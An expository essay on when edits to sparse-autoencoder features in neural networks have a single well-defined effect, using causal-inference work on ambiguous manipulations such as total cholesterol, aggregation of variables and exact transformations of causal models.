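# Well-defined interventions on learned features in neural networks

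## Neurons, features and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers in this field describe a network's internal state in terms of features, which are properties the network appears to represent, such as "this text is in French". They also edit features by switching them off or turning them up while the network runs, and observe how the output changes. They draw causal conclusions from these edits, for instance that a certain feature makes a language model refuse requests. However, a feature summarises many neurons, and several different changes to the neurons can give it the same value. If those changes lead to different outputs, the edit has no single effect. An intervention on a feature is well-defined when every permitted way of carrying it out has the same effect on the outcome under study.

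### Activations and polysemantic neurons

A network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. A layer of *m* neurons produces *m* activations, which form a vector h, a point in a space with one axis per neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer language model whose layer of interest had 512 neurons, so the layer's activations on each word or word fragment were a point in a 512-dimensional space. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also carry a running vector called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output.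 Researchers treat its coordinates in the same way.

Most axes do not have a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older vision model, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

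Neurons can be polysemantic simply because features don't line up with the neuron axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two features, with values f₁ and f₂, each start on their own neuron and are then rotated together by 45°. The neurons now carry (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so each responds to both features. The rotation loses no information and keeps the two feature directions at right angles, and reversing it puts each feature back on its own neuron. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) see little reason to expect features in the residual stream, in particular, to line up with its coordinate axes.

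A deeper source is superposition, in which a network represents more features than the layer has dimensions. A space of *m* dimensions has only *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so some features must overlap, and reading one feature picks up traces of others. This works as long as few features are active at once. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane at angles of 120°. When one feature is active with strength t, a reading along its own direction gives t and readings along the other two give −t/2, which a ReLU discards, so the recovery is exact. When all three are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this state from one in which no feature is active.

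Polysemantic neurons can arise even without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues were surprised to find when they tried to train superposition away. Their explanation uses a toy model with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next word perfectly when A is present and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Ordinary training therefore leads to the polysemantic neuron, which has the lower loss.

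### Features as directions

All of this makes single neurons a poor unit of description, and researchers look along other directions in the activation space. The assumption behind the search is the linear representation hypothesis: on ordinary inputs, h is approximately a sum of fixed directions w₁, w₂ and so on, each multiplied by the degree to which the input has the corresponding property. A neuron that does have one meaning is the special case where the direction runs along an axis. To read feature *i* one takes the dot product of h with some reading direction v_i, that is, multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up. Shi and colleagues split the result into three terms:

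v_i · h = (v_i · w_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i · w_j) f_j + v_i · ξ

The first term is the signal. The sum is cross-talk from features whose directions overlap with v_i, and ξ is the part of h the features do not account for.

In a trained network nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that estimates them from a large sample of activation vectors. Its encoder computes a value for every SAE feature *j*,

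z_j = ReLU(e_j · h + b_j),

where e_j is the encoder direction and b_j a constant that acts as a threshold. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from those values:

h = Σ_j z_j d_j + b + ε.

Here d_j is the decoder direction of feature *j*, b is a constant vector, and ε is the reconstruction error. The second equation is exact because ε is defined as the remainder. The direction used to read a feature may differ from the direction used to write it. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two to be equal, partly because they expected them to be nearly the same, while Bricken and colleagues used separate encoder and decoder matrices. The dictionary usually has more features than the layer has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096.

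With more directions than dimensions, many different combinations of features add up to the same h, and the training objective has to select among them. For each activation vector the SAE minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ_j z_j,

in which ĥ is the reconstruction (h without ε) and α is a number the researcher picks. The squared distance rewards accuracy. The other term charges for every unit of feature value, and so pushes most of the z_j to zero on any given input. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of the directions, because the SAE could otherwise dodge the charge by making the vectors longer and the values smaller. A larger α gives descriptions with fewer active features and a larger error. The price showed up when they transplanted feature values from one sentence to another in the language model Pythia-410M. A few features from a sparse dictionary moved the model's predictions a long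 way towards those for the other sentence, but with larger α the predictions never came as close, however many features they transplanted.

The SAE's training objective has no term for what the network does with h afterwards. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage, because downstream effects can then be used to check the features. It also means that training alone does not guarantee that the rest of the network depends on z_j. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, classify the SAE's output as associational evidence, a compact description of the activations that may not be the only one. Finding out whether the network uses a feature requires intervening on it.

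### Causal models and do(X = x)

The standard formalism for interventions is the structural causal model: a set of variables, and for each variable an equation that determines its value from its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* illustrates it with a gas grill, which a simplified version reduces to two variables. Let Flame and Meat each run from 0 to 3, from no flame to high and from raw to well done. The equations are

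Flame = knob setting,
Meat = Flame.

Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x). Suppose the knob is at 3. Under do(Flame = 1), perhaps because somebody has shut off the gas and lit a small fire of another fuel, the second equation still holds and the meat comes out rare. Under do(Meat = 1), where somebody swaps in a rare steak, the flame stays at 3, because an intervention on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. *Observing* a variable, however, can provide information about its causes. If the meat is rare and nobody has touched the grill, one may infer that the flame was low.

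A trained network with fixed weights is already a model of this kind. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small one as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two layers, and Y is the output. Setting one neuron of H₂ to zero replaces that neuron's equation with a constant and leaves f₃ unchanged. Softer interventions change an equation so that the result still depends on its causes. For example, researchers steer a model by adding a fixed vector to a layer. The network has no hidden randomness, so the same input and intervention always produce the same output.

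Experimenters have unusually strong control over neural networks. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* notes that one can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. A doctor, by contrast, does not have the equations of the body and cannot set the level of one substance in the blood while holding every other process fixed. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast deep learning models with weather, brains and economies, because researchers can measure and manipulate the models' small-scale variables "with perfect precision and accuracy".

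The new value can be anything, such as zero, a perturbed copy of the old value, or the value that the same variable takes on another input. Copying the value from another input is called an interchange intervention. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and stores the subtotal in one particular neuron. On the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the subtotal is 4 and the output is 9. On 4, 5 and 6, the subtotal is 9. If the neuron holds the subtotal, copying its activation from the second run into the first should change the first run's output to 14 (the copied 9 plus the third input, 5), and any other result counts against the hypothesis.

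### An instruction with several meanings

In these examples, the experimenter chooses a neuron or a whole layer and gives a value for each neuron chosen, which fully specifies the intervention. A feature, by contrast, is not one of the network's own variables. The researcher calculates it from many neurons' activations using a fixed function. The activations are micro-variables, the variables the network computes with, and the feature is a macro-variable. Replacing many micro-variables with a few macro-variables in this way is called coarse-graining.

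Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations n₁ and n₂, both currently at 1, and a feature F is their sum. A researcher wants to know the effect of do(F = 4). The neurons could go to (4, 0), (2, 2) or any other pair that adds up to 4. Each pair is a realisation of the edit. Let the next layer also have two neurons, A = n₁ + n₂ and B = ReLU(n₁ − n₂).

| Realisation (n₁, n₂) | F | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
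| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The edit's effect on A is 4 whichever realisation the researcher picks, but its effect on B could be anything from 0 to 4. So whether do(F = 4) is well-defined depends on the outcome being measured. For B the instruction is incomplete, and more precise measurement cannot fix that. Real layers allow a much wider choice of realisation. In a layer of 512 neurons, fixing one linear feature constrains one dimension and leaves 511 free.

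A natural remedy is to specify what should stay constant. Let G = n₁ − n₂ be a second feature, which is 0 in the starting state. "Set F to 4 and hold G at 0" has exactly one realisation, (2, 2), because the two feature values determine both neurons' activations. But an SAE has more features than the layer has neurons. Suppose there is a third feature, K = n₁, which starts at 1. Then no pair of activations changes F while holding both G and K constant. For example, F = 4 and G = 0 force K to be 2. Geiger and colleagues identify the same obstacle in a more general form, in which interventions that overwrite whole neurons cannot isolate quantities spread over overlapping sets of neurons.

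### Three questions about a feature edit

*Does any neuron-level change realise the edit?* The instruction about F, G and K fails this test. The edit do(F = −1) also fails if n₁ and n₂ are ReLU outputs, because two non-negative numbers cannot have a negative sum. Such an edit has no effect to measure, though software may do something similar, such as writing negative numbers into neurons that could never produce them.

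An intervention on a feature is well defined if all allowed realisations of it have the same effect, a condition that the theory of causal consistency makes formal. Much depends on which realisations are allowed. A researcher can always get a unique answer by fixing a convention, such as moving the activation vector only along the feature's decoder direction, and most SAE experiments do so. The result then describes only that movement. Calling it the effect of the *feature* implies that other ways of producing the same feature value would have the same effect, which the experiment has not tested.

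An intervention may put the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. Suppose n₁ and n₂ are equal on every ordinary input. The state (2, 2) then lies within the network's natural distribution, but (4, 0) occurs only if someone intervenes. What the network does at (4, 0) is a fact about the network, but it may be irrelevant to explaining its ordinary behaviour. Interchange interventions offer partial protection because, as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes, they use only values that variables take on actual inputs. However, copying n₁ from an input with state (4, 4) into a run with state (0, 0) still gives (4, 0), a combination that no ordinary input produces. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) uses a stricter method, changing the input and letting the change travel through the unmodified network. The network can reach every resulting state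 by itself, but a new input may alter many other features along with the intended one.

The answers can depend on each other. If the two neurons are always equal on ordinary inputs and the researcher allows only natural states, then (2, 2) is the only realisation of do(F = 4). The edit is then well-defined, and its effect on B is 0. But under this restriction the researcher will not see that B responds to the difference between the neurons, which matters when an unusual input or a cruder edit makes them unequal.

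## Total cholesterol: a cause whose manipulation is ambiguous

Philosophers and statisticians had a medical example of this problem, total cholesterol, long before anyone edited a feature in a language model. Total cholesterol is roughly the sum of the cholesterol carried in the blood by two kinds of particle, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). In the example, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it, so two treatments can change the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on heart disease. Total cholesterol is the macro-variable, and LDL and HDL are its micro-variables.

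### Diets that disagree

Spirtes and Scheines (2004) describe a hypothetical case in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Researchers find that people with high total cholesterol have more heart disease, conclude that total cholesterol is the cause, and recommend diets that lower it. They do not know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. The diets change the two in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give conflicting results.

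Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation *ambiguous* when the value chosen for a variable does not fully determine the values of the underlying causal variables. The usual theories of causal inference rule this out by assuming that an ideal manipulation of exactly one variable has the same effect on the rest of the system however it is done.

In their numerical version, LDL and HDL can each be low or high, and the total can be low, medium or high.

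| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In the population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so the overall probability of heart disease is about 0.48. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8.

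Spirtes and Scheines consider four replies to someone who asks for the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium. One can state the whole range of effects, put prior probabilities on the underlying variables and average over them, say "can't tell", or give a single figure such as 0.1. The single figure is misleading unless it comes with a warning that other figures were possible. A randomised trial gives this kind of misleading answer. If the trial drug works through HDL, the trial will yield 0.1, and its data won't show that a drug working through LDL would have produced 0.8. Randomisation deals with differences between the patients in the two groups but doesn't remove the ambiguity, because everyone in the treatment group takes the same drug.

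An ambiguous manipulation can still have a definite effect. Suppose the four probabilities in the table were 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. Both ways of reaching a medium total would then give a 0.3 probability of heart disease, so Spirtes and Scheines would call the effect on heart disease *determinate*. The effect on another illness in their model would still be indeterminate, because that illness depends only on HDL. Its probability is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when HDL is low.

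Researchers who had never heard of LDL or HDL could sometimes tell whether heart disease depends only on total cholesterol or also on the mixture, because the HDL-related illness is evidence about a patient's HDL level. A doctor who already knows a patient's total can learn more about the heart risk from that illness if the mixture matters, but not if only the total does. Spirtes and Scheines show that a search procedure can use such independences to return the correct effect in the determinate case and "can't tell" in the ambiguous one.

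Procedures of this kind normally assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data follows from the structure of the causal graph, not from a numerical coincidence. But total cholesterol has a determinate effect on heart disease only if two separate probabilities happen to be equal. The standard assumption rules out that coincidence and so entails that the effect is never determinate. Spirtes and Scheines therefore have to relax the assumption to allow for cases where the effect is determinate.

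### The effect as a weighted sum

The ambiguity gets worse with continuous quantities. Suppose a patient's risk score is 2·LDL − HDL, and a treatment raises total cholesterol by 10 units.

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| +5 | +5 | +10 | +5 |
| 0 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| +20 | −10 | +10 | +50 |

If LDL rises by x, HDL must change by 10 − x, and the risk changes by 3x − 10, which can be any number depending on x.

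*Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) covers the general linear case. Its examples come mostly from economics and epidemiology, where researchers estimate the effects of totals of unlike things, such as years of education, gross domestic product or calories eaten. Let the aggregate be A = Σ α_j A_j, where the A_j are the components and the α_j are fixed weights. Let the outcome be Y = Σ β_j A_j plus the influence of other causes, so that β_j is the effect of one unit of component j. Tsao and colleagues hold that any causal claim about an aggregate presupposes a distribution over its components, even if nobody states it. This aggregate-constrained component intervention distribution, as they call it, specifies how the components are distributed when their weighted sum is set to a given value a.

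The effect follows in a few lines. Suppose that under do(A = a) the average value of component j is c_j + d_j·a, so that d_j is the amount by which component j rises for each unit added to the aggregate. The components have to give the right total for every a:

Σ α_j (c_j + d_j·a) = a.

This is possible only if Σ α_j c_j = 0 and Σ α_j d_j = 1. The average outcome is Σ β_j (c_j + d_j·a) plus a constant, and adding one unit to a therefore changes it by

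effect = Σ β_j d_j, where Σ α_j d_j = 1.

The β_j describe the system and the d_j describe what the experimenter does. For cholesterol, both α's are 1 and the β's are 2 and −1. Changing the total through LDL alone means d = (1, 0) and gives an effect of 2 per unit. Changing it through HDL alone gives −1, and an even split gives 0.5. These are the effects in the first three rows of the table, divided by ten. Random scatter around the averages does not alter the expected effect, provided the total still reaches its intended value.

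The effect is independent of the d_j only if β_j = τα_j for every component, with the same number τ throughout. Setting d_j = 1/α_j and the other d's to zero puts the whole change into component j and gives an effect of β_j/α_j, so these ratios must all equal some τ if every realisation is to have the same effect. Conversely, if β_j = τα_j for every component, then Σ β_j d_j = τ Σ α_j d_j = τ, whatever the d's are. Tsao and colleagues call this condition proportional aggregation. It means that the components influence the outcome only through their total. For education, an extra year of kindergarten would have to raise later wages as much as an extra year of high school. Epidemiologists call the broader assumption that an outcome does not depend on how a treatment came about *treatment variation irrelevance*. In the linear setting, an aggregate satisfies this assumption exactly when proportional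 aggregation holds.

A feature that is a weighted sum of neuron activations has the same form. The α's are then the weights that compute the feature, the β's are the output's sensitivities to the individual neurons, and the d's give the direction in which an edit moves the activations.

Epidemiologists had already needed such a distribution for treatments that come in several versions. *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2013) starts from the common assumption that a treatment has only one version. When a treatment has several, the paper defines effects by, among other methods, assigning the versions according to a distribution fixed in advance. Tsao and colleagues also require that the intervention cut the components off from their usual causes. Otherwise one could "set" the total to a by waiting for patients whose total happens to be a. Even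 if neither LDL nor HDL affected the heart, patients with high totals would be sicker if some inherited trait raised both cholesterol and the risk of heart disease. One would then mistake the trait's influence for an effect of cholesterol.

Researchers often cannot intervene on a treatment, so they look for an instrument, a variable that shifts the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. A well-known study of education and wages used people's quarter of birth. Tsao and colleagues show that if an instrument shifts component j by δ_j, the standard estimate of the treatment's effect is Σ β_j δ_j / Σ α_j δ_j. This is the effect of moving the components in the mixture that the instrument produces. For example, a gene variant that adds 3 units of LDL for every unit of HDL would give an estimate of (2·3 − 1)/4 = 1.25 per unit of total cholesterol, while a variant that raised only HDL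 would give −1. Each estimate would be correct for its own mixture, but neither would predict the effect of a new drug.

Comparing instruments partly tests proportional aggregation. If it holds, all the instruments must agree, so disagreement is evidence against it. Agreement is weaker evidence for it, because two instruments that shift the components in the same ratio will agree whatever the β's are. Tsao and colleagues simulated the usual statistical test for such disagreement on data sets of 1,000 observations. The test behaved as expected with two strong instruments but had practically no power with two weak ones.

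### Obesity and the side effects of interventions

Epidemiologists have long disputed a case that looks similar, the effect of obesity on mortality, which many observational studies have estimated to be strong. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, object that these studies do not specify which interventions on body mass index they are comparing. The same person could reach the same index through exercise, diet or surgery, and the chance of dying might depend on the method. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes them as calling the outcome a person would have had at a body mass index of 20 "too vague a concept". To inform policy, Hernán and Taubman would rather study behaviour that people can change.

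Critics thought this went too far. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that, by the same reasoning, high blood pressure and the BRCA1 gene variants would no longer count as causes of disease, and epidemiologists could study only interventions. In *Authors' Reply to*, a response to critics of that paper, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) complain that this school of thought leaves it unclear what an intervention is, and ask what makes one well defined.

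Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, answers that Hernán and Taubman confuse a cause with the means of producing it. Exercise lowers weight and also affects the body in other ways. These are side effects of exercise, and they do not make the effect of obesity undefined. The operation do(obesity = x) sets a person's obesity directly, without exercise or diet. No doctor can do this, but Pearl imagines Nature doing it, for example by raising the fat content of a certain muscle by 1 per cent.

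Pearl supports this with cases in which nobody worries about how the cause is changed. The pressure in a tyre cannot change unless the volume, temperature or amount of gas changes too, yet we talk without difficulty about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a ride is. Likewise, a government may be able to restrict cigarette advertising but not to stop people smoking, yet researchers still want to know the effect of smoking itself on cancer. That effect is a stable biological fact that carries over from one society to another, and knowing it helps predict the results of many policies. For example, if smoking had no effect on cancer, one could conclude that a cigarette tax would not reduce cancer either.

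This seems right as a reply about side effects, but it does not resolve the ambiguity in manipulating total cholesterol. LDL is *part* of the total, so changing LDL is one way to change the total. Even an all-powerful Nature would have to choose a mixture when setting the total to medium. Pearl's own account leaves room for this ambiguity. He grants that body mass index is a coarse proxy and that a vector of factors should ideally describe obesity. He also notes that a partly specified action, such as "paint the wall red or blue", has a range of effects unless one adds further assumptions. "Set the total to medium" is also partly specified. In his appendix, he quotes an encyclopedia article on cholesterol to show how scientists ordinarily talk about causes in the body, and the article attributes the harm to LDL and the protection to HDL.

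*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) proposes that an intervention on X is well defined if two conditions hold. The effect of X on the outcome must be sufficiently determinate under ideal interventions, and the available intervention must allow researchers to identify that effect. Total cholesterol fails the first condition, and Dong calls it a *heterogeneous* variable with respect to heart disease. A weight-loss programme may fail the second because it is "ham-handed", meaning that it affects the outcome through a path that bypasses weight.

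If an intervention is ham-handed, researchers may be able to measure the extra path separately, subtract it, and keep using the variable. No such adjustment will help with a heterogeneous variable such as total cholesterol. Changing the total while holding LDL fixed just changes HDL, so the researcher has in effect replaced the total with its two components. Dong points out that Hernán and Taubman's argument does not show that the effect of obesity is ill-defined. Whether it is depends on how fat tissue causes disease, which is a question for physiologists.

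Dong's larger subject is how scientists should choose their variables. Many writers on causal inference accept the rule that X is suitable as a cause of Y only if there are well-defined interventions on X with respect to Y. The statistician Paul Holland read the rule strictly and admitted only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment, which excludes every physiological state. Dong is more permissive, because coarse variables are easier to measure and cover more cases, which may justify some ambiguity. For example, biodiversity is a doubtful cause of an ecosystem's stability in general, because equally diverse habitats can differ in how their species interact, but it may be an adequate one among habitats with similar interactions. Dong offers no threshold for how much ambiguity is too much, and doubts that a rigorous general definition is possible.

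### Effects relative to a realisation

A heterogeneous variable can still be used if the causal claim specifies how it is realised. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) do this in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*. The theory of exact transformations accepts a macro-model only if every allowed realisation has the same effect on the other macro-variables, which Zhu and colleagues consider too strict for most practical purposes. They assign each macro-intervention a probability distribution over micro-states with the required macro-value. The effect is then well-defined, but only relative to that distribution.

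More than the size of the effect can depend on the choice. In a toy model by Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, the direction of causation does too. Let X₁ determine Y₁, and let Y₂ determine X₂:

Y₁ = X₁,
X₂ = Y₂.

The macro-variables are the average of the two X's and the average of the two Y's. Someone who can act only on X₁ and Y₁ will find that raising the X average raises the Y average, but not vice versa. Someone who can act only on X₂ and Y₂ will find the opposite, so the two will disagree about which average is the cause even though they are studying the same system. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the causal direction depends on the available actions as well as the system. They propose starting with a list of elementary actions and defining the causal structure by what those actions change.

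Zhu and colleagues show that confounding is relative in the same way. Two identical shops each sell two products, whose sales vary independently. Suppose one product costs 10, the other costs 2, and their sales vary equally. The owners want to know how revenue depends on the total number of items sold. In past records, each extra item sold goes with 6 more in revenue on average, because it is equally likely to be either product.

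The owner of shop A raises total sales while keeping the mix of products found in the records, and revenue rises by 6 per item, matching the records. The owner of shop B leaves sales of the expensive product alone and advertises the cheap one to bring total sales to the target, and revenue rises by 2 per item. The difference between this effect and the 6 per item in the records comes entirely from how shop B's owner intervened. Such a gap is normally a sign of a hidden common cause of sales and revenue, but there is none here.

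Zhu and colleagues also describe the opposite situation, in which a real common cause goes undetected. Suppose customers who come for a promotion each buy one discounted item and one full-price item. Full-price sales are then correlated with discount revenue that they do not cause. If the full prices differ enough, the owner can distribute extra full-price sales across the products so that their effect on revenue matches the correlation in the records. No such distribution exists if the full prices are all the same.

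They propose doing what shop A did, which they call a *natural macro-intervention*. It sets the macro-variable to a value and gives the micro-variables the distribution observed among cases with that value. If nothing confounds the micro-variables with the outcome, the effect of this intervention equals the observed relation between the macro-variables. This holds because the outcome's distribution given the micro-state is the same whether one sets that state or observes it, and the natural intervention averages over micro-states with the observed weights. An analyst can thus estimate the effect from existing data without knowing the micro-level equations.

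In Spirtes and Scheines's population, about 27 per cent of people with a medium total have high HDL and low LDL, and the other 73 per cent have the reverse. A natural intervention that sets everyone to medium therefore gives a probability of heart disease of 0.27 × 0.1 + 0.73 × 0.8, or about 0.61. This answer is definite but depends on the population. If high HDL were three times as common and everything else in the model stayed the same, the probability would fall to about 0.32, even though cholesterol would affect each patient's heart as before. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on context.

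They also mention that this ambiguity does no harm in thermodynamics. For a gas in equilibrium, the distribution of molecular states at a given pressure and volume is the same whether somebody set those quantities or only observed them. This helps to explain why tyre pressure, Pearl's example, is an unproblematic cause, since the gas returns to its natural distribution after every intervention. In the cholesterol example, no such process brings LDL and HDL back to their usual proportions after a diet or a drug has changed them.

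The natural choice is also not always the one a decision-maker has in mind. A company that expands into a new country with similar customers sells more of everything in the same proportion, at the same average price. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a perfectly interpretable way to raise total sales, though it generally differs from how the company's mix of sales varies from day to day. "Natural" can also be ambiguous in a chain of causes. If X affects Y and Y affects Z, an intervention on the Y total could copy the micro-states usual for that total, or those usual for that total *and* the current X total. The two have the same effect on the Z total only if the X total gives no further information about the Z total once the Y total is known.

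Natural interventions are also limited to values that occur. Tsao and colleagues observe that ordinary data may contain no combination of components that yields the value an experimenter wants, and that people often ask causal questions to predict what happens outside the usual range. Even within that range, the natural answer averages over differences that may matter a great deal. The figure of 0.61 is what to expect if the population's usual mixture persists, but a company developing a drug for people with a medium total needs to know about the 0.1 and the 0.8.

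## Averages of variables: when a coarse description stays causally consistent

Some coarse variables have the same effect however an experimenter sets them. Suppose two causes, W₁ and W₂, determine two effects:

Z₁ = 3W₁ + W₂,
Z₂ = 2W₂.

An experimenter sets the average of W₁ and W₂ to 1 and measures the average of Z₁ and Z₂. Many pairs of values for W₁ and W₂ average to 1, and they give different values of Z₁ and Z₂, but the average of the Z's is always 3. In a second system, where Z₁ has the same equation but Z₂ is always 0, the average of the Z's depends on how the experimenter divides the total between W₁ and W₂.

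| (W₁, W₂) | Average of W | (Z₁, Z₂), first system | Average of Z | (Z₁, Z₂), second system | Average of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | (6, 0) | 3 | (6, 0) | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (4, 2) | 3 | (4, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | (2, 4) | 3 | (2, 0) | 1 |

The difference comes from the coefficients. They form a matrix A with a row for each effect and a column for each cause, so that Z = AW. The sum of a column is how much one unit of that cause adds to the total of the Z's. In the first system both columns sum to 3, so adding a unit to either cause changes the total by the same amount. In the second they sum to 3 and 1. Equal column sums are a case of the proportional aggregation that Tsao and colleagues require, with the average of the Z's as the outcome.

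Even in the first system, the average of the W's has no well-defined effect on Z₁ alone, which is 6 in the first row and 2 in the last. This average is a well-defined cause only because the researcher averaged the effects too.

### Exact transformations

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give a general definition of agreement between a detailed causal model and a coarse one. Each model has its equations, a probability distribution for the noise, and a list of allowed interventions. Two functions connect the models. The function τ turns each detailed state X into a coarse state, and ω turns each allowed detailed intervention into a coarse one. The coarse model, with variables Y, is an *exact transformation* of the detailed model if ω is surjective and order-preserving (both explained below) and if, for every allowed detailed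 intervention i,

distribution of τ(X) under do(i) = distribution of Y under do(ω(i)).

The equation requires that intervening on the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the coarse model with it.

This equality rules out ambiguous interventions. If ω maps two detailed interventions to the same coarse one, the right-hand side is the same for both, so the left-hand side must be too. In the second system above, (2, 0) and (0, 2) both become "set the average of W to 1", but the first gives Z an average of 3 and the second gives it an average of 1, so no coarse equation can be correct for both. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that ambiguous manipulations, such as changing total cholesterol, arise from inexact transformations.

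*Surjective* means that every coarse intervention corresponds to at least one allowed detailed intervention. This requirement excludes coarse interventions that nobody could carry out, such as setting the sum of two ReLU neurons to −1.

The function ω has to be *order-preserving*, which means it preserves a natural order among interventions. One intervention comes before another if the second makes all the same settings and possibly more. For example, do(X₂ = 0) comes before do(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0), and doing nothing comes before every other intervention.

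Rubenstein and colleagues show that matching distributions alone does not make a coarse model causally consistent. In their example, X₁ varies at random, X₂ always equals −X₁, and the coarse variable S is their sum. S is therefore always 0 unless somebody intervenes, for example by setting X₂ to 0, which makes S equal X₁. Suppose the coarse model has S vary by itself, with the same distribution as X₁. One could then match the untouched detailed system to do(S = 0) in the coarse model, and do(X₂ = 0) in the detailed system to the untouched coarse model. All the distributions would agree, but the coarse model would describe an untouched system as one in which somebody had intervened.

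Requiring that "do nothing" in the detailed model corresponds to "do nothing" in the coarse model is not enough. Suppose X₁ is always 1 and X₂ varies. Setting X₂ to 0 makes S equal to 1, and then also setting X₁ to 0 makes S equal to 0. The second intervention adds to the first in the detailed model, but in the coarse model do(S = 0) contradicts do(S = 1), so a researcher could not use the coarse model to follow several edits made in sequence.

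Applying one exact transformation after another gives an exact transformation, so a model can be simplified in stages. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that dropping variables with no effects on other variables is also exact, as is dropping variables that nobody intervenes on, provided the model has no causal loops. Dropping a common cause leaves its effects with correlated noise, which their definition permits.

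### The averaging theorem

Their theorem on averages covers n causes and m effects in a linear model with noise. Each cause W_j is pure noise, and each effect is

Z_i = Σ_j A_ij W_j + F_i,

where F_i is the noise in that effect. The noise terms can have any joint distribution, so hidden influences may affect causes and effects together. The theorem has two conditions. Every column of A must have the same sum, a, and the allowed interventions must be limited to doing nothing, setting all the W's, setting all the Z's, or setting all of both.

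Write W̄, Z̄ and F̄ for the three averages. Adding up the equations for the effects and dividing by m gives

Z̄ = (1/m) Σ_j (Σ_i A_ij) W_j + F̄ = (a/m) Σ_j W_j + F̄ = (an/m) W̄ + F̄.

Only the average of the W's remains. In the example, a is 3 and n and m are both 2, so the slope is 3, as in the table. The original statement of the theorem gives the slope as a/m, which would be 1.5 here. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) restates the theorem with the correct factor.

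The second condition matters as much as the first. If the list also included setting W₁ to 2 and leaving W₂ to vary, the average W̄ would be 1 + W₂/2, so W̄ would still vary, and Z̄ would too. Every coarse intervention except "do nothing" holds at least one coarse variable constant, so none of those would match. "Do nothing" would not match either, because fixing W₁ changes the distribution of W̄. The transformation would therefore no longer be exact, even though the equations have not changed. Rubenstein and colleagues say that larger sets of interventions would break each of their examples in this way.

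### Averages over time

A similar result holds for averages over time, but only with the right weights. Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, study two quantities that change in steps:

X_{t+1} = αX_t + noise,
Y_{t+1} = βX_t + γY_t + noise.

The question is whether one can drop the time index and simply say that X causes Y. Take α = γ = 0.5 and β = 1. In undisturbed data, the best prediction of Y_t from X_t has a slope of αβ/(1 − αγ), or about 0.67. But if an experimenter holds X at the value x for all time, Y settles around βx/(1 − γ) = 2x, a slope of 2. The slopes differ because the prediction uses X at one moment, while the intervention fixes X at every moment.

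Janzing and colleagues solve this by choosing a different macro-variable. Substituting the second equation into itself repeatedly shows that Y_t depends on the past of X only through

S_t = X_{t−1} + 0.5X_{t−2} + 0.25X_{t−3} + …

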